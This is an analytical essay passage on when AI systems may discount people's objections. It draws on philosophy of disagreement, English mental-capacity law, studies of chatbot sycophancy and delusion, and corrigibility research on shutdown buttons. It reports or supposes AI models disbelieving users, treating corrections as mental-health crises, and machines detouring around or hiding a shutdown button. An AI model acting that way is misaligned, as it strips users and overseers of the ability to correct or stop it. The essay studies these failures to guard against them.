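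Even the published figure could mislead a doctor. Bamboo Health developed the model on about 5,000 people who had died of accidental overdoses and 500,000 who hadn't. Its reported results imply that the model caught about 57 percent of the deaths. If the company measured those results on a group with the same mix, then at a clinic where one patient in a thousand will die of an overdose, fewer than a quarter of the patients the model flags will die of one. The model also doesn't measure honesty, only the risk of a fatal overdose, and a woman on a high dose may be in real danger while telling the truth about her pain.

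Burns, in *The epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically-sensitive domains*, replies to Pozzi that almost all of these criticisms also apply to doctors. Doctors underestimate women's pain even without software, and nobody can inspect a doctor's mind to see which prejudice affected a decision. A well-built model gives consistent answers that outsiders can examine and correct. Burns accepts that the current scores may not meet this standard. On the evidence of Wang and colleagues, they don't, because nobody outside the company can check the formula, and being open to checking is the main advantage a simple formula has over a person.

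Data from phones and watches can be used to infer someone's mental state, which may lead to similar disputes. A patient might say she is well while her sleep and typing patterns suggest a relapse. Slack and Barclay urge caution about using such inferences in psychiatry because they could entrench the injustices that patients already face. They don't try to settle in general whether the patient's account or the data should prevail.

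### What carries over to AI overseers

Insight scales are circular because they count a patient's disagreement with a diagnosis as poor insight, even when the diagnosis is wrong. Almost the same problem can arise, without any ill will, when a company scores raters by their agreement with an estimated right answer. If the estimate is wrong, the company marks the retired nurse down for correctly disagreeing with it.

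A label can also spread, as Kathryn's score followed her from the hospital to the pharmacy. In the same way, if the home-care assistant logs the man's objection as agitation, the nurse, the daughter and any other program that reads the log will give his word less weight from the start, though none of them will have heard what he said about the tablet.

People who expect to be disbelieved stop objecting, as experienced psychiatric patients do. People overseeing an AI system may also stop if they see that their objections change nothing, and a system that learns from feedback could then treat their silence as approval.

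Prejudice in Fricker's sense may not apply to programs. A program has no emotional investment in thinking badly of anyone, and raters as such are not a stigmatised group. But a program can reproduce the effects of prejudice from records that prejudiced people made, or from a proxy such as distance to a pharmacy. Whether this counts as testimonial injustice depends partly on how the term is defined, but the patient goes without pain relief in either case.

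Later endorsement is weaker evidence for an AI system than for a hospital. The Maudsley researchers could ask patients for their views without involving the doctors who had overridden them. An assistant that talks to the man every day can influence what he thinks of its decisions, much as an analyst can influence what a patient remembers, so his eventual thanks would be little evidence that those decisions were right.

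Power is the largest difference. A psychiatrist can detain a patient, while the developers of an AI system can retrain it or switch it off, so for now they have much more power than any patient. Users have less power than developers. The assistant has no legal authority over the man, but it controls his pill dispenser. The law that allowed doctors to detain the former nun also gave her a tribunal, which heard her case within days and could overrule them. The man has nobody to appeal to unless someone builds in a way to appeal, and he may never learn that the assistant has discounted what he said.

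## Judging impairment without using the objection as proof

People do become confused, so an assistant that looks after an old man will sometimes have to judge whether he is. His disagreement with the assistant is the most readily available evidence. Philosophers have argued over whether such disagreement can count as a sign of confusion, and English law has rules for doctors and carers who have to make much the same judgment.

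### Two judges at a horse race

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2007 that you may not downgrade an equal merely because the two of you disagree. He imagined two friends who watch the same horse race. One is confident that Horse A won, and the other is equally confident that Horse B did. His argument runs like this:

1. Before the race, you think that if the two of you disagree, each of you is equally likely to be mistaken.
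2. Suppose that once you do disagree, you may still be 70 percent sure that you are the one who is right.
3. Each disagreement then gives you some evidence that you are the better judge. After a hundred of them, you would credit yourself with about seventy correct calls and your friend with thirty.
4. But nobody has told either of you who won any of the races, and comparing two lists of verdicts can't show which list is better.
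5. So you may not be 70 percent sure, or favour your own verdict by any other margin.

Elga held that you can't establish that you are the better judge of races by grading someone else's judgments against your own, even if you did judge the races better. The assistant graded the man in the same way when it became 98 percent sure he was confused after three objections, although it never considered him an equal.

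Elga's rule also applies when one judge is more reliable than the other. You should be as confident that you are right as you would have expected to be, beforehand, about a disagreement in these circumstances. If you knew that your friend can't think straight in hot weather and would be the mistaken one in 80 percent of hot-day disagreements, then on a hot day you should be 80 percent sure that your friend is wrong. The assistant should likewise consider how often it has been right when the man objected. Suppose a nurse checked twenty of his past objections and found that he was right about eleven. Unless something about today is unusual, the assistant should think it 55 percent likely that he is right again, however good its own case for nine o'clock seems.

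### Christensen's independence principle

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), David Christensen states the general principle, which he calls Independence. Under this principle, a person assessing how much someone else's contrary belief should move them must not rely on the reasoning that led to their own belief.

Christensen's case for it starts from a point both sides of the debate accept, that how far a critic should move you depends on how reliable you take the critic to be. If you could use the disputed reasoning to judge that reliability, you could always argue that your conclusion is true, so the critic is wrong this time and the criticism gives you no reason for doubt. A layman could dismiss a whole field of experts this way. Since that is plainly a bad way to reason, the judgement of reliability has to rest on something else. Even most philosophers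 who reject his general view concede that if two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill and get 43 and 45 dollars, each should become much less sure.

The principle still allows a good deal of evidence. *Formulating Independence* (Christensen, 2019) separates relying on your reasoning from relying on facts about it. You may take into account that your friend is bad at sums with sevens in them and that this bill has three sevens. A pilot may take into account that she worked out her fuel at an altitude where lack of oxygen impairs thinking, but she may not repeat the reasoning, get the same answer and conclude that she is thinking clearly. Likewise, the assistant may consider that it drew up the new schedule without any information about the man's nights, but it may not cite the schedule's merits as proof that he is confused.

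An assistant that follows the principle will sometimes give way when it was right. Thomas Kelly, one of the principle's critics, describes two people with the same evidence, only one of whom has read it correctly. If they regard each other as equals, it seems that both must move to the middle, so the one who was right ends up with a less accurate view. Christensen accepts that she should move. In his view, the disagreement is real evidence that happens to mislead her, and the other person is still at fault for his original mistake.

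### Extreme claims

Some claims seem to count against the person who makes them. In one of Christensen's examples, you work out your share of the bill on paper, check it, repeat it on a calculator and get 43 dollars every time. Your friend, who seems to have been just as careful, says it is 45. Many people think you may stay confident, and critics conclude that you can use your own sum against her after all.

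Christensen replies that you can judge the other diner more likely to be wrong without relying on your own sum. Two careful people splitting a bill with calculators almost never reach different answers, so something odd has happened, such as a joke, a lie, drink or a breakdown. You can rule out most of these for yourself but not for her. You could have reasoned this way before the bill arrived, so the argument doesn't depend on the answer being 43.

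I find a weak point in this reply only when a machine borrows it.

An AI system can rule out a malfunction of its own only if it has some way to detect one. Christensen describes a drug-trial volunteer who feels as clear-headed as ever on the active pill but gets his algebra wrong. He then watches a tape of himself heatedly defending obviously mistaken answers. The faulty machine in Carey's game also did not detect its error, which came from a sign its programmer had got wrong. If an objection seems absurd to an AI system, that is evidence that either the system or the person has gone badly wrong. Unless someone has tested the system, it is much weaker evidence that the person has.

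The same gap appears when there are repeated objections. Christensen imagines that 99 in 100 almanacs are right 98 percent of the time and the rest are nearly always wrong. You have good reason to trust the publisher of yours. If a stranger's almanac contradicts it once, your confidence in the disputed fact should fall from 98 to about 60 percent. If the stranger's almanac contradicts yours seventeen times in a row, one of the two is almost certainly bad, and because you are sure of your publisher, you can go back to trusting your own. Without that independent reason to trust your publisher, the seventeen disagreements would show only that one of the almanacs is bad.

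Errol Lord argues in *From Independence to Conciliationism* (2013) that Independence is false. Suppose you have moved into a flat and keep getting the last tenant's post. A sorter at the post office sees the letters and believes the tenant still lives there. Surely you can dismiss her belief on the grounds that you live there and the tenant doesn't. Under Independence, you could point out that you have more evidence than the sorter, but you couldn't cite the evidence itself, which Lord finds bizarre.

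His example is persuasive when one side can see more than the other. With the water tablet, though, the man lives in the flat and the assistant does the sorting.

Philosophers have not settled the dispute. Bogardus's *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View* (2009) defends Elga's conclusion but rejects both Elga's and Christensen's explanations of the awkward cases. Moon's *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers further counterexamples and a revised principle that avoids them. Justin reports in *More hope for conciliationism* (2025) that the view that disagreement should greatly lower your confidence has had a largely negative reception.

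### When independent grounds run out

Christensen also imagines a man in a foil hat who says that most people are deluded and that Elvis told him only those with foil hats can think straight. He disputes nearly everything you believe, so once you set aside the disputed beliefs, you have almost nothing left to judge him by. If you had to give way to anyone you couldn't independently show to be less reliable than you, you would have to give way to him.

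Christensen therefore prefers a rule that you defer to another person only to the extent that you have independent reason to think them reliable. When there is hardly any evidence, people may trust their own thinking by default. Elga discusses a more ordinary case, in which two friends disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Neither regards the other as an equal on abortion, because each thinks the other is wrong about all the related questions.

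An AI system that trusted its own judgment over people's objections by default would give the least weight to the people it knew least about, including every new user. That default is reasonable for someone accosted by a stranger who seems delusional, but English law starts from the opposite one, presuming that people have mental capacity unless it is shown that they lack it.

### Capacity in English law

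The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs when doctors, carers and courts in England and Wales may decide for someone else. They must assume that a person has capacity, meaning the ability to make the decision, unless someone establishes otherwise. Before treating anyone as unable to decide, they must take all practicable steps to help that person do so. They may not infer incapacity merely from an unwise decision.

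Under section 2 of the Act, a person lacks capacity only "in relation to a matter" and "at the material time", and only because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Age, appearance, a diagnosis or odd behaviour can't establish this alone. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* add that someone may have capacity for one matter and not for another, or lose it temporarily. Section 3 requires the person to be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision, but it doesn't require them to agree with the doctor.

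*Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Second Reading Briefing* (Owen, Ruck Keene and Sleeman, 2025) sets out the order for assessing capacity that the Supreme Court has confirmed. The assessor identifies the decision and the relevant information, in that order, and then asks whether the person can process that information. The assessor considers whether an impairment is the cause only after finding that the person can't. An assessor who can't resolve a doubt must conclude that the person has capacity.

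The three of them nevertheless want to drop that presumption from a bill on assisted dying, where an unresolved doubt would count in favour of letting someone end their life. They argue that the Act's default suits decisions about care because someone else can make those decisions in the best interests of a person who lacks capacity. So the right default depends on what happens if it is wrong. Elga's and Christensen's arguments don't cover this, because they concern what to believe and not who should decide.

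Judges have applied the Act in different ways. *Dangerous Liaisons* (Case, 2016) examined 57 judgments that discussed capacity in detail. In one, doctors had proposed an amputation for a woman with schizophrenia. She did not believe she was ill and played down the danger of doing nothing, but the judge found that she could make the decision and called her evasions "understandable human ways of dealing with her predicament".

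In another, a woman with schizophrenia had the capacity to conduct her own court case, but the judge found that she lacked the capacity to decide whether to sign a tenancy for supported housing, largely because she rejected her diagnosis. She had objected that she might be unsafe there, and the judge accepted this as a good and rational reason. There was also evidence that she would probably have made the same choice even if she had believed she was ill. Case thinks the ruling came very close to treating her disagreement as a symptom.

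### Who gets an assessment

Evidence suggests that staff tend to question capacity when patients refuse. According to Case, several witnesses told a House of Lords committee in 2013 that refusal was the only trigger for assessments in medical settings. A study of hospitals that year raised a similar concern, and other research suggested that staff often assume people lack capacity simply because they refuse a place in a care home. In a 2012 study of hospital discharges, assessors who disagreed with patients' decisions were "prone to interpret the decision as lacking insight".

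These sources describe a pattern but do not measure how much more likely an assessment is after a refusal than after consent. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* does not settle the question, because it did not study why staff made assessments. The Lords committee also heard of the opposite failure, in which staff used the presumption of capacity as an excuse to do nothing while vulnerable people came to harm. Understanding of the Act remains patchy. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental capacity myths* (2025) reports that many care managers and staff still lack confidence in applying it, and its *Capacity, presumptions and doubts* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal has only now clarified the role of capacity in assessments under the Care Act.

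There is a case for scrutinizing refusals most closely. *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment in patients*, a study of acute medical wards, notes that busy doctors often presume capacity unless a patient refuses or shows obvious signs of mental disorder. It suggests this may be the best acceptable policy, since capacity is hard to assess before the patient faces a specific choice.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients accept a treatment and 100 refuse it, and that 90 of those who accept and 40 of those who refuse lack the capacity to decide. Refusers are four times as likely to lack capacity, so a hospital with little time might sensibly assess them first. If it assesses nobody else, it will miss the 90 who accepted, and its records will show only refusers as lacking capacity. A developer who trains an error model on those records will teach it to associate impairment with objection,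 because it will see no impaired patients who agreed.

### Four tests

Taken together, the philosophy and the law suggest four questions to ask before a system discounts an objection:

- Would the evidence of impairment still exist if the person had agreed?
- Does the impairment affect this particular judgement, at this time?
- Would the same evidence have led the system to doubt the person's approval?
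- What could the person, or anyone else, do to show that the system is wrong?

Relevance matters because impairments are often narrow. Christensen describes a doctor who rules out two diseases from one blood test, the first by simple reasoning and the second by complicated statistics. She then learns that someone has given her a drug that impairs only statistical reasoning. She should lose confidence in her conclusion about the second disease but not the first.

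A system can treat approval and objection fairly without discounting them equally, because some conditions bias people in one direction. A hiker's optimism, for example, can make her underrate the chance of rain. But a system that doubts only a person's objections needs evidence that the condition produces false objections and not false approvals. If the system's assumptions are self-sealing, it also needs some check other than the person's objections to find out whether those assumptions are wrong.

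### Applying them

Ignoring a toddler who presses a car's off switch is easy to justify. The child's age is known before the press, hardly any toddler can judge a car's driving, and a sensible designer wouldn't let the child start the car either. The toddler can't pass a test of competence, but a parent watching by video can overrule the car. The man's age of 78 doesn't justify ignoring his objection in the same way, because plenty of 78-year-olds manage their own tablets.

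Suppose a drunk driver orders his car to hand him the wheel. Coventry City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains that the Mental Capacity Act can cover an inability to decide caused by drugs or alcohol, though public safety is also at stake here. A breath test gives evidence that doesn't depend on what he wants. Alcohol affects both his driving and his judgment of it, so his assurance that he feels fine is weak evidence that he can drive. He may still be right that he needs to be sick, and if he tells the car to pull over, it should do so at the first safe place. The car should also distrust his approval of a faster route. After a night's sleep, he can take another breath test to show that he is sober.

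The company can judge whether a rater is tired from her hours and working speed, since neither depends on which answers she rejects. Fatigue probably affects her judgment of a long technical answer more than of a one-line insult. If the company gives her late rejections less weight, it should do the same with her late approvals, unless a check shows that tiredness pushes her one way. For that check, a rested colleague could label a sample of the same answers without seeing her labels. The sample wouldn't show which of her other labels are wrong. If 8 percent of her late rejections turn out to be mistaken, compared with 4 percent of her early ones, any one late rejection is still very probably right, and the company would do better to send her home earlier.

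The tests work badly for an operator under duress. Suppose a gunman makes her order an AI system to shut down. Her judgement may be sound, but the order doesn't express it. Owen and colleagues found a similar gap in the Act, which requires an impairment of the mind or brain and so may not cover someone who can't decide because of another person's pressure. They found no amendment that would close it without fundamentally changing the Act's model of capacity. A silent alarm could provide independent evidence of the threat, and a colleague elsewhere could confirm or cancel the order. If the gunman makes her type "carry on" instead, that order deserves just as much suspicion. But none of the four questions settles whether the system should obey when refusing could get her shot and obeying could give the gunman what he wants.

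The man with the water tablet has objected to taking it at nine. If the assistant's only evidence of confusion is that objection, it fails the first question. His missed doses are independent evidence, perhaps of forgetfulness, but they reveal little about whether he knows that the tablet will get him up at night. If he can explain that, and understands what may happen when he misses doses, he is using the relevant information. The assistant should also consider whether it would have questioned his state if he had tapped "OK". If not, it has no good reason to question it now. If a nurse finds him lucid, the assistant should correct both the schedule and the note about agitation in its log.

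He may understand all this and still prefer unbroken sleep to slightly better treatment for his heart. The tests can't show that he is wrong, because there is no agreed right answer, and the Act allows him to make an unwise choice.

If a patient has a fever from an infection, doesn't know where he is and tells the assistant to cancel all his tablets, it has good reason to doubt him. It would have equal reason to doubt his consent to a new drug. A doctor can examine him again once the infection clears. His confusion doesn't prove that his existing prescriptions are right for someone with an infection, so the doctor should check those too.

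The evidence may also be mixed. Suppose he got the day of the week wrong this morning but can say exactly why he doesn't want the tablet at nine, and the nurse can't come until Thursday. The tests don't specify how much confusion counts as impairment, or whether the assistant should follow his wishes until she arrives. This hardly matters for the water tablet, because going back to eight o'clock does almost no harm. If he had asked to stop a drug that he can't safely miss for three days, the assistant would need to reach a doctor by phone that evening.

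## What deployed assistants do when users object

The man's home-care assistant is invented, but real chatbots receive objections constantly, and some are instructed to watch for signs of mental illness. Researchers have measured fairly well how often chatbots give way when users push back. There is much less evidence, most of it anecdotal, on how often chatbots attribute an objection to the state of the person making it.

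### A model that rejected the date

On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model the date while testing it. Its training data ended in 2024, and it insisted that the year was still 2024. As BusinessGhana reported, Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results. The model accused him of trying to trick it with AI-generated fakes and described the "dead giveaways" it saw in the images. Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to turn on its web search tool. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the news, accepted the date and apologised for "gaslighting" him. He thought he might have been given an early version with out-of-date instructions.

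The model thought Karpathy was trying to deceive it, and nothing in his account suggests that it took him for confused or unwell. But his evidence failed for much the same reason that repeated objections can fail. A forger can produce any number of articles, so each new one was about as consistent with forgery as with the true date. The search results persuaded the model because they didn't come through Karpathy.

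Karpathy could at least see that the model disbelieved him. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, read summaries of Gemini 3's reasoning and found that it was treating her factual articles as fiction set in the future. It returned the edits she had asked for without any hint of this. We can't judge from two anecdotes how common such disbelief is, but hers suggests that users won't always notice it.

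### Complaints turned into feelings

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as mental-health counsellors. It lists seven kinds of harm, including gaslighting, which distorts or invalidates a client's experience, and overpathologising, which treats ordinary emotions as disorders. It combines these with four counsellor roles, defined by whether the counsellor or the client starts the harm and how directly the counsellor takes part.

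For each of the 28 combinations, another model plays a client with one of 58 psychological profiles and talks to the counsellor for up to ten turns. It is instructed to draw out the harm being tested. A language model judge scores the result from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (severe harm). If the score is below 2, the software revises the client's approach and tries again, up to five times.

Depending on the model, 91 to 99.7 percent of conversations reached a score of 2 or more, compared with 53 to 87 percent without the revisions. These figures don't estimate how often real clients come to harm, because the simulated client is meant to cause a failure and the judge's label for a score of 2 is "minimal concern". The scores also depend heavily on the judge. When a different model rescored the replies, the two judges agreed on whether a reply was harmful only 41 to 62 percent of the time.

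In one example, a client says that a friend keeps cancelling plans and doesn't seem to value her time. The counsellor remarks on how much she cares about the friendship, then wonders whether "your feelings about it are a bit heightened right now", shifting the subject from what the friend did to the client's emotions. In a more serious example, a client who has already said that her partner reads her messages adds that he is now checking her location. The counsellor suggests that noticing these things so often may be a pattern in how she experiences the relationship, treating her repeated reports as a reason to doubt her.

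These cases show only that a model can write the kind of sentence a system would need to explain away objections to its own conduct, since neither client is objecting to the AI itself. They were also among the types of harm on which the human experts agreed least, which is understandable because gentle doubt is sometimes right. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) quotes a user whose chatbot endorsed every suspicion the user had about a colleague, and who later decided that the conflict had been imaginary. A counsellor could avoid both unfounded doubt and automatic agreement by asking how often the friend had cancelled and what reasons she gave.

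### Why companies ask models to watch for illness

Anthropic says that Claude's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation starts, includes guidance on sensitive conversations. A separate, smaller model scans conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm and can trigger a banner with helpline details. Anthropic has also inserted a reminder into long conversations, which Fitzgerald quotes in *The Long Conversation Problem*. Its instructions were to look for signs that a user might unknowingly be experiencing "mania, psychosis, dissociation, or loss of attachment with reality", avoid reinforcing the beliefs involved, skip flattery, and point out flaws in users' theories.

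According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in autumn 2025 that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health.

The wording that Fitzgerald quotes concerns beliefs that might be delusional, and doesn't tell Claude to treat disagreement as a symptom. But a user who insists that the model is wrong is also expressing a belief, and the model often has only the conversation to judge it by. If Gemini 3 had been following a similar instruction, it might have concluded that a man who kept saying the year was 2025 was delusional instead of dishonest.

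The companies have a strong reason for these instructions, because models can make delusions worse by agreeing with them. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, created 30 fictional users based on 40 real reports of chatbots reinforcing delusions. A language model played each user in matched pairs of conversations, one with distress alone and the other with the same distress tied to a delusion, such as a belief that self-harm had a spiritual purpose. In the delusional versions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 affirmed the delusion in fewer than 5 percent of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41 percent, and three smaller open models in 53 to 61 percent. Delusional framing also made models up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the user toward help.

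*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found similar results in real conversations. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in only 56 percent of the 69 cases in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. They encouraged or facilitated violence in 17 percent of the cases in which users expressed violent thoughts.

These logs came from people who had got into trouble, so they don't show how common such trouble is. To study that, Anthropic analysed about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A model rated roughly one in 1,300, or more than a thousand conversations, as having severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality, most often because Claude had validated what the user said. The rating measures potential rather than confirmed harm.

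In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them continued to give approving ratings. A system that doubts only objections would have missed these cases because the misleading feedback was positive.

Telling a model to pay attention to the user's state doesn't necessarily help. Aquilina and colleagues found that having models assess the user's distress before each reply didn't reduce how often they affirmed delusions. Having them assess whether the user was delusional, and then work out how to respond, did reduce it. But the models most prone to affirming delusions were also unreliable at recognising them. A model that makes this assessment may also mistake a true account for a delusion, as the psychiatrist did when the young man accurately reported abuse.

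Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075 percent of harmless requests on subjects such as suicide prevention research, which is reassuring about false alarms. However, the test used single requests, not objections, and Anthropic ran it without the system prompt, so we can't use it to judge how that prompt's instructions affect users who disagree.

### Users who say their disagreement was treated as illness

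The closest reported case to an assistant treating corrections as symptoms comes from Reddit. Noshin and Sultana collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum, from July to December 2025. One user said that when they repeatedly corrected false information from ChatGPT, it twisted their words and kept sending links to a mental-health crisis line. The user said it admitted its mistake only after they had Gemini check the disputed claims.

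If it happened as described, the user was right, kept saying so, and was treated like someone in crisis. But this is one person's recollection, which the researchers paraphrased to protect the user's identity and could not check against a transcript. We also don't know what triggered the links. An angry phrase might have set off an automatic filter without any part of the system interpreting the corrections themselves as a sign of illness, though the user would have had trouble telling the difference.

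Another user in the same study complained that ChatGPT answered corrections by saying "you misunderstood that". This also places the fault with the user, but in their reading of a sentence rather than their mental health. Noshin and Sultana don't estimate how common such complaints are. They found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so even a careful count would be weak evidence about ordinary conversations.

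Fitzgerald's opinion piece is about the long-conversation reminder, which users could read in Claude's displayed reasoning. He argues that the reminder made users feel watched and judged, and quotes one who said that every long conversation ended up being about the reminders. He says the reminder appeared just after he had criticised it, but also that it appeared in long conversations whatever their content, so its timing is not evidence that the system took his criticism as a symptom.

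Fitzgerald wants safety instructions of this kind to be hidden from users, which would have spared some of them the distress of reading the instructions. But users can't challenge a model's doubts about them if they don't know it has instructions to doubt them. Patients had the same problem with hidden opioid risk scores.

Users in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of clinicians and of people who seek mental-health support from chatbots, described a related experience. One was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when the chatbot said it couldn't break curses, which the user hadn't asked it to do. Like the staff who detained the former nun, the chatbot seems to have reacted to the religious subject without finding out what the person meant by it. However, it misread a request rather than discounting an objection.

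### How often models give way

The evidence for the opposite failure, giving in too readily, is much stronger because researchers can test for it using questions with known answers. They ask a model a question, object to its answer, and count how often it changes its answer.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview depart from Bayes' rule in two ways when revising answers. Having already chosen an answer made the models more confident in it and less likely to change it. But they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answer, relative to advice that supported it.

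*Room to Reconsider* measured the harm and benefit of pushback in four small open models. After each answer, the user said only, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B had enough room to reason, it abandoned 13.6 percent of its right answers and corrected 43.2 percent of its wrong ones. It started with about 660 right answers out of 1,000, so it lost about 90 and gained about 147, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points even though the user had given it no information.

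If $k$ is the share of right answers that a model abandons and $c$ is the share of wrong answers that it corrects, pushback improves accuracy when the model's initial accuracy is below

$$\frac{c}{c+k}$$

For Qwen3-4B on these questions, the threshold is about 76 percent. A model that was right 95 percent of the time and changed its answers at the same rates would lose about 11 percentage points of accuracy. So the more accurate a model is, the stronger the reason for it to keep its answer when a user asks only "are you sure?" about a factual question.

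A model can appear to concede without changing its answer. Another of the four, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80 percent of its replies to the challenge with a concession, such as "You're right" or an apology, but abandoned only about 20 percent of its correct answers.

Larger models vary widely in how they respond to objections. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* compared how often models adopted an answer that contradicted their own when it came from a user and when it came from a credible source. The suggested answer was wrong for half the questions and right for the rest.

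| | Adopts the user's answer | Adopts a credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks far better by the usual measure of sycophancy, but it also ignored the textbook or the expert about three times in four, including when they were right. Telling a single model to be less sycophantic had a similar effect. It deferred less to users but also trusted credible sources less, even though the instructions mentioned only users.

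Training models to resist sycophancy can also make them reject correct objections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) used 1,000 questions that models had got wrong and had a simulated user hesitantly suggest the right answer. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting sycophancy accepted only 27 to 47 percent of these corrections. Models trained with the paper's own method, which rewards reasoning through the question, accepted 65 to 80 percent. Anthropic describes a milder version of this trade-off in Claude Haiku 4.5, which it trained to push back more. The model was better than Opus 4.5 at recovering from conversations that had gone wrong (37 percent compared with 10 percent), but testers sometimes found its pushback excessive.

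Yielding to an objection matters most when the user is objecting to a safety limit. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots on mental-health conversations with adolescents. The failure rate rose when the teenager pushed back on a limit, by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse and 9.7 points for advice on medication. A prompt written with teenagers in mind cut these increases to 4.0 and 7.7 points. An assistant that gave those objections less weight would have served the teenagers better.

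### What a direct test would need to vary

None of these studies directly measures how often a model treats an objection as a symptom, and such a study may not exist yet. Counting changed answers isn't enough, because a model that keeps its answer may have checked the objection and found it mistaken, or may have ignored it because the user seemed upset.

A direct test would first have to vary whether the user is right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) already separates a model that drops a right answer under pressure without evidence from one that corrects a wrong answer when given evidence. The test would then vary the information the model has about the user while keeping the wording of the objection the same. The user might say nothing about health in one version, mention a diagnosis of bipolar disorder that has been stable for years in another, and not know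 what day it is in a third.

In an invented example, a model undoes 80 percent of its wrong actions when an ordinary user objects, but only 55 percent when the user has mentioned a stable diagnosis. The diagnosis has no bearing on whether the action was wrong, so the 25-point gap measures how much the model unjustifiably discounts that user's objections. The model also undoes 30 percent of its right actions when the ordinary user objects, but only 10 percent for the user with the diagnosis. A benchmark that tested only right actions would score this prejudice as an improvement because it would look like less sycophancy.

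The users should agree in some versions and object in others. If the model suggests a helpline to 20 percent of users with the diagnosis who object and to 5 percent of those who agree, it is treating the objection itself as a sign of illness. The researchers could run every version with and without a wellbeing instruction in the system prompt to see whether the instruction widens that gap. They could also vary how angry the user sounds and how often the user objects, since people naturally get angry and repeat themselves when they are ignored.

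Most existing tests use factual questions, but the man with the water tablet wants his assistant to undo something it did. The test should include objections to the assistant's actions as well as its answers. It should also continue after the objection, in case the model politely changes course but then trusts the user less on the next request. Some of the users in the test should really be confused and ask for something dangerous, or a model could get a perfect score by obeying everyone.

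Researchers can easily record whether the model changed course, but judging whether its reply treated the user as ill is harder, as the disagreement between the two judges in MHSafeEval suggests. Clinicians could rate the replies without knowing whether the user had been right, and researchers could check how closely the clinicians agree before trusting any rate based on their judgments.

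## Design rules that limit or forbid the discounting of objections

A developer could learn from such a test that an assistant unfairly discounts some people's objections. The developer could then make certain objections binding, so that the assistant complies with them regardless of what it believes about the person, or let the assistant keep weighing objections but limit how much it may discount them.

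### Five demands on a machine with an off switch

Work on binding rules usually starts from *Corrigibility* (2015), in which Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong studied a machine with a shutdown button. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their demands roughly like this:

1. The machine shuts down when someone presses the button.
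2. It doesn't stop anyone from pressing the button.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. Any other agents it creates also obey orders to shut down.
5. As long as nobody presses the button, it pursues its ordinary goal.

Nothing on the list depends on whether the person at the button is right, calm or well.

It is hard to meet all five requirements at once. A machine that gets more reward by staying on has an incentive to hide the shutdown button, and one that gets more by shutting down has an incentive to make someone press it. Carey tried to balance these incentives by adjusting rewards in the game where a programmer's sign error makes one machine in ten overrate a risky path. If the machine gets 100 points for shutting down, even a machine without the error shuts down every time, and the human gains nothing. An older idea, utility indifference, rewards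 the machine for shutting down with exactly the points it expected to get by carrying on. In Carey's simple version, this works if avoiding the button loses the machine 0.01 points, but the machine avoids the button if doing so gains it 0.01 points, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts.

### A shutdown order that the machine doesn't interpret

Carey's alternative is to hard-code the machine to shut down whenever the human orders it to. The machine does not first infer anything from the order about the human's goals or reliability, so its error model does not affect how it responds to that one order.

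With the hard-coded shutdown, the human can order the safe option every time, then order a shutdown if the machine takes the risky path anyway. Nine machines in ten work properly and earn 1, and the faulty one shuts down and earns 0, so the average is 0.9. When the machine could decide for itself whether to shut down, the human lost on average with every strategy. A human who instead allows the risky path whenever it is good would average 1.45 with the hard-coded shutdown and −1.05 without it.

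This protection fails if the machine can avoid the place where the button works. The faulty machine is sure that the risky path is good, so it expects any shutdown order to be a mistake and takes a detour around that place. It has discounted the objection before anyone makes it, and the human again cannot stop the machine.

The separate shutdown module that Carey recommends isn't enough by itself. The machine must also have no reason to remove or ignore the module, and some small reason to keep it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't describe one in detail.

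The man with the water tablet could have a "Put it back" button on his dispenser. It would run a small program, outside the scheduling software's control, that restores the last timetable he or his nurse agreed to. If the assistant moves the tablet from eight o'clock to nine, he can press the button to move it back. But the assistant might still change when he takes the tablet in a way the button doesn't cover, such as by asking the pharmacy to pack it with his evening medicines.

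### Taking away the reason to avoid the button

Some recent proposals try to change an agent's preferences so that it has no reason to look for a workaround. In 2025 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed training agents to have preferences only between "lives" of the same length, where a life ends when someone shuts the agent down. Thornley calls them POST-agents, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories".

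Suppose an assistant's only objective is to maximize the number of doses the man takes. It can leave his off button alone or hide it, but hiding it takes effort that would otherwise have secured one more dose.

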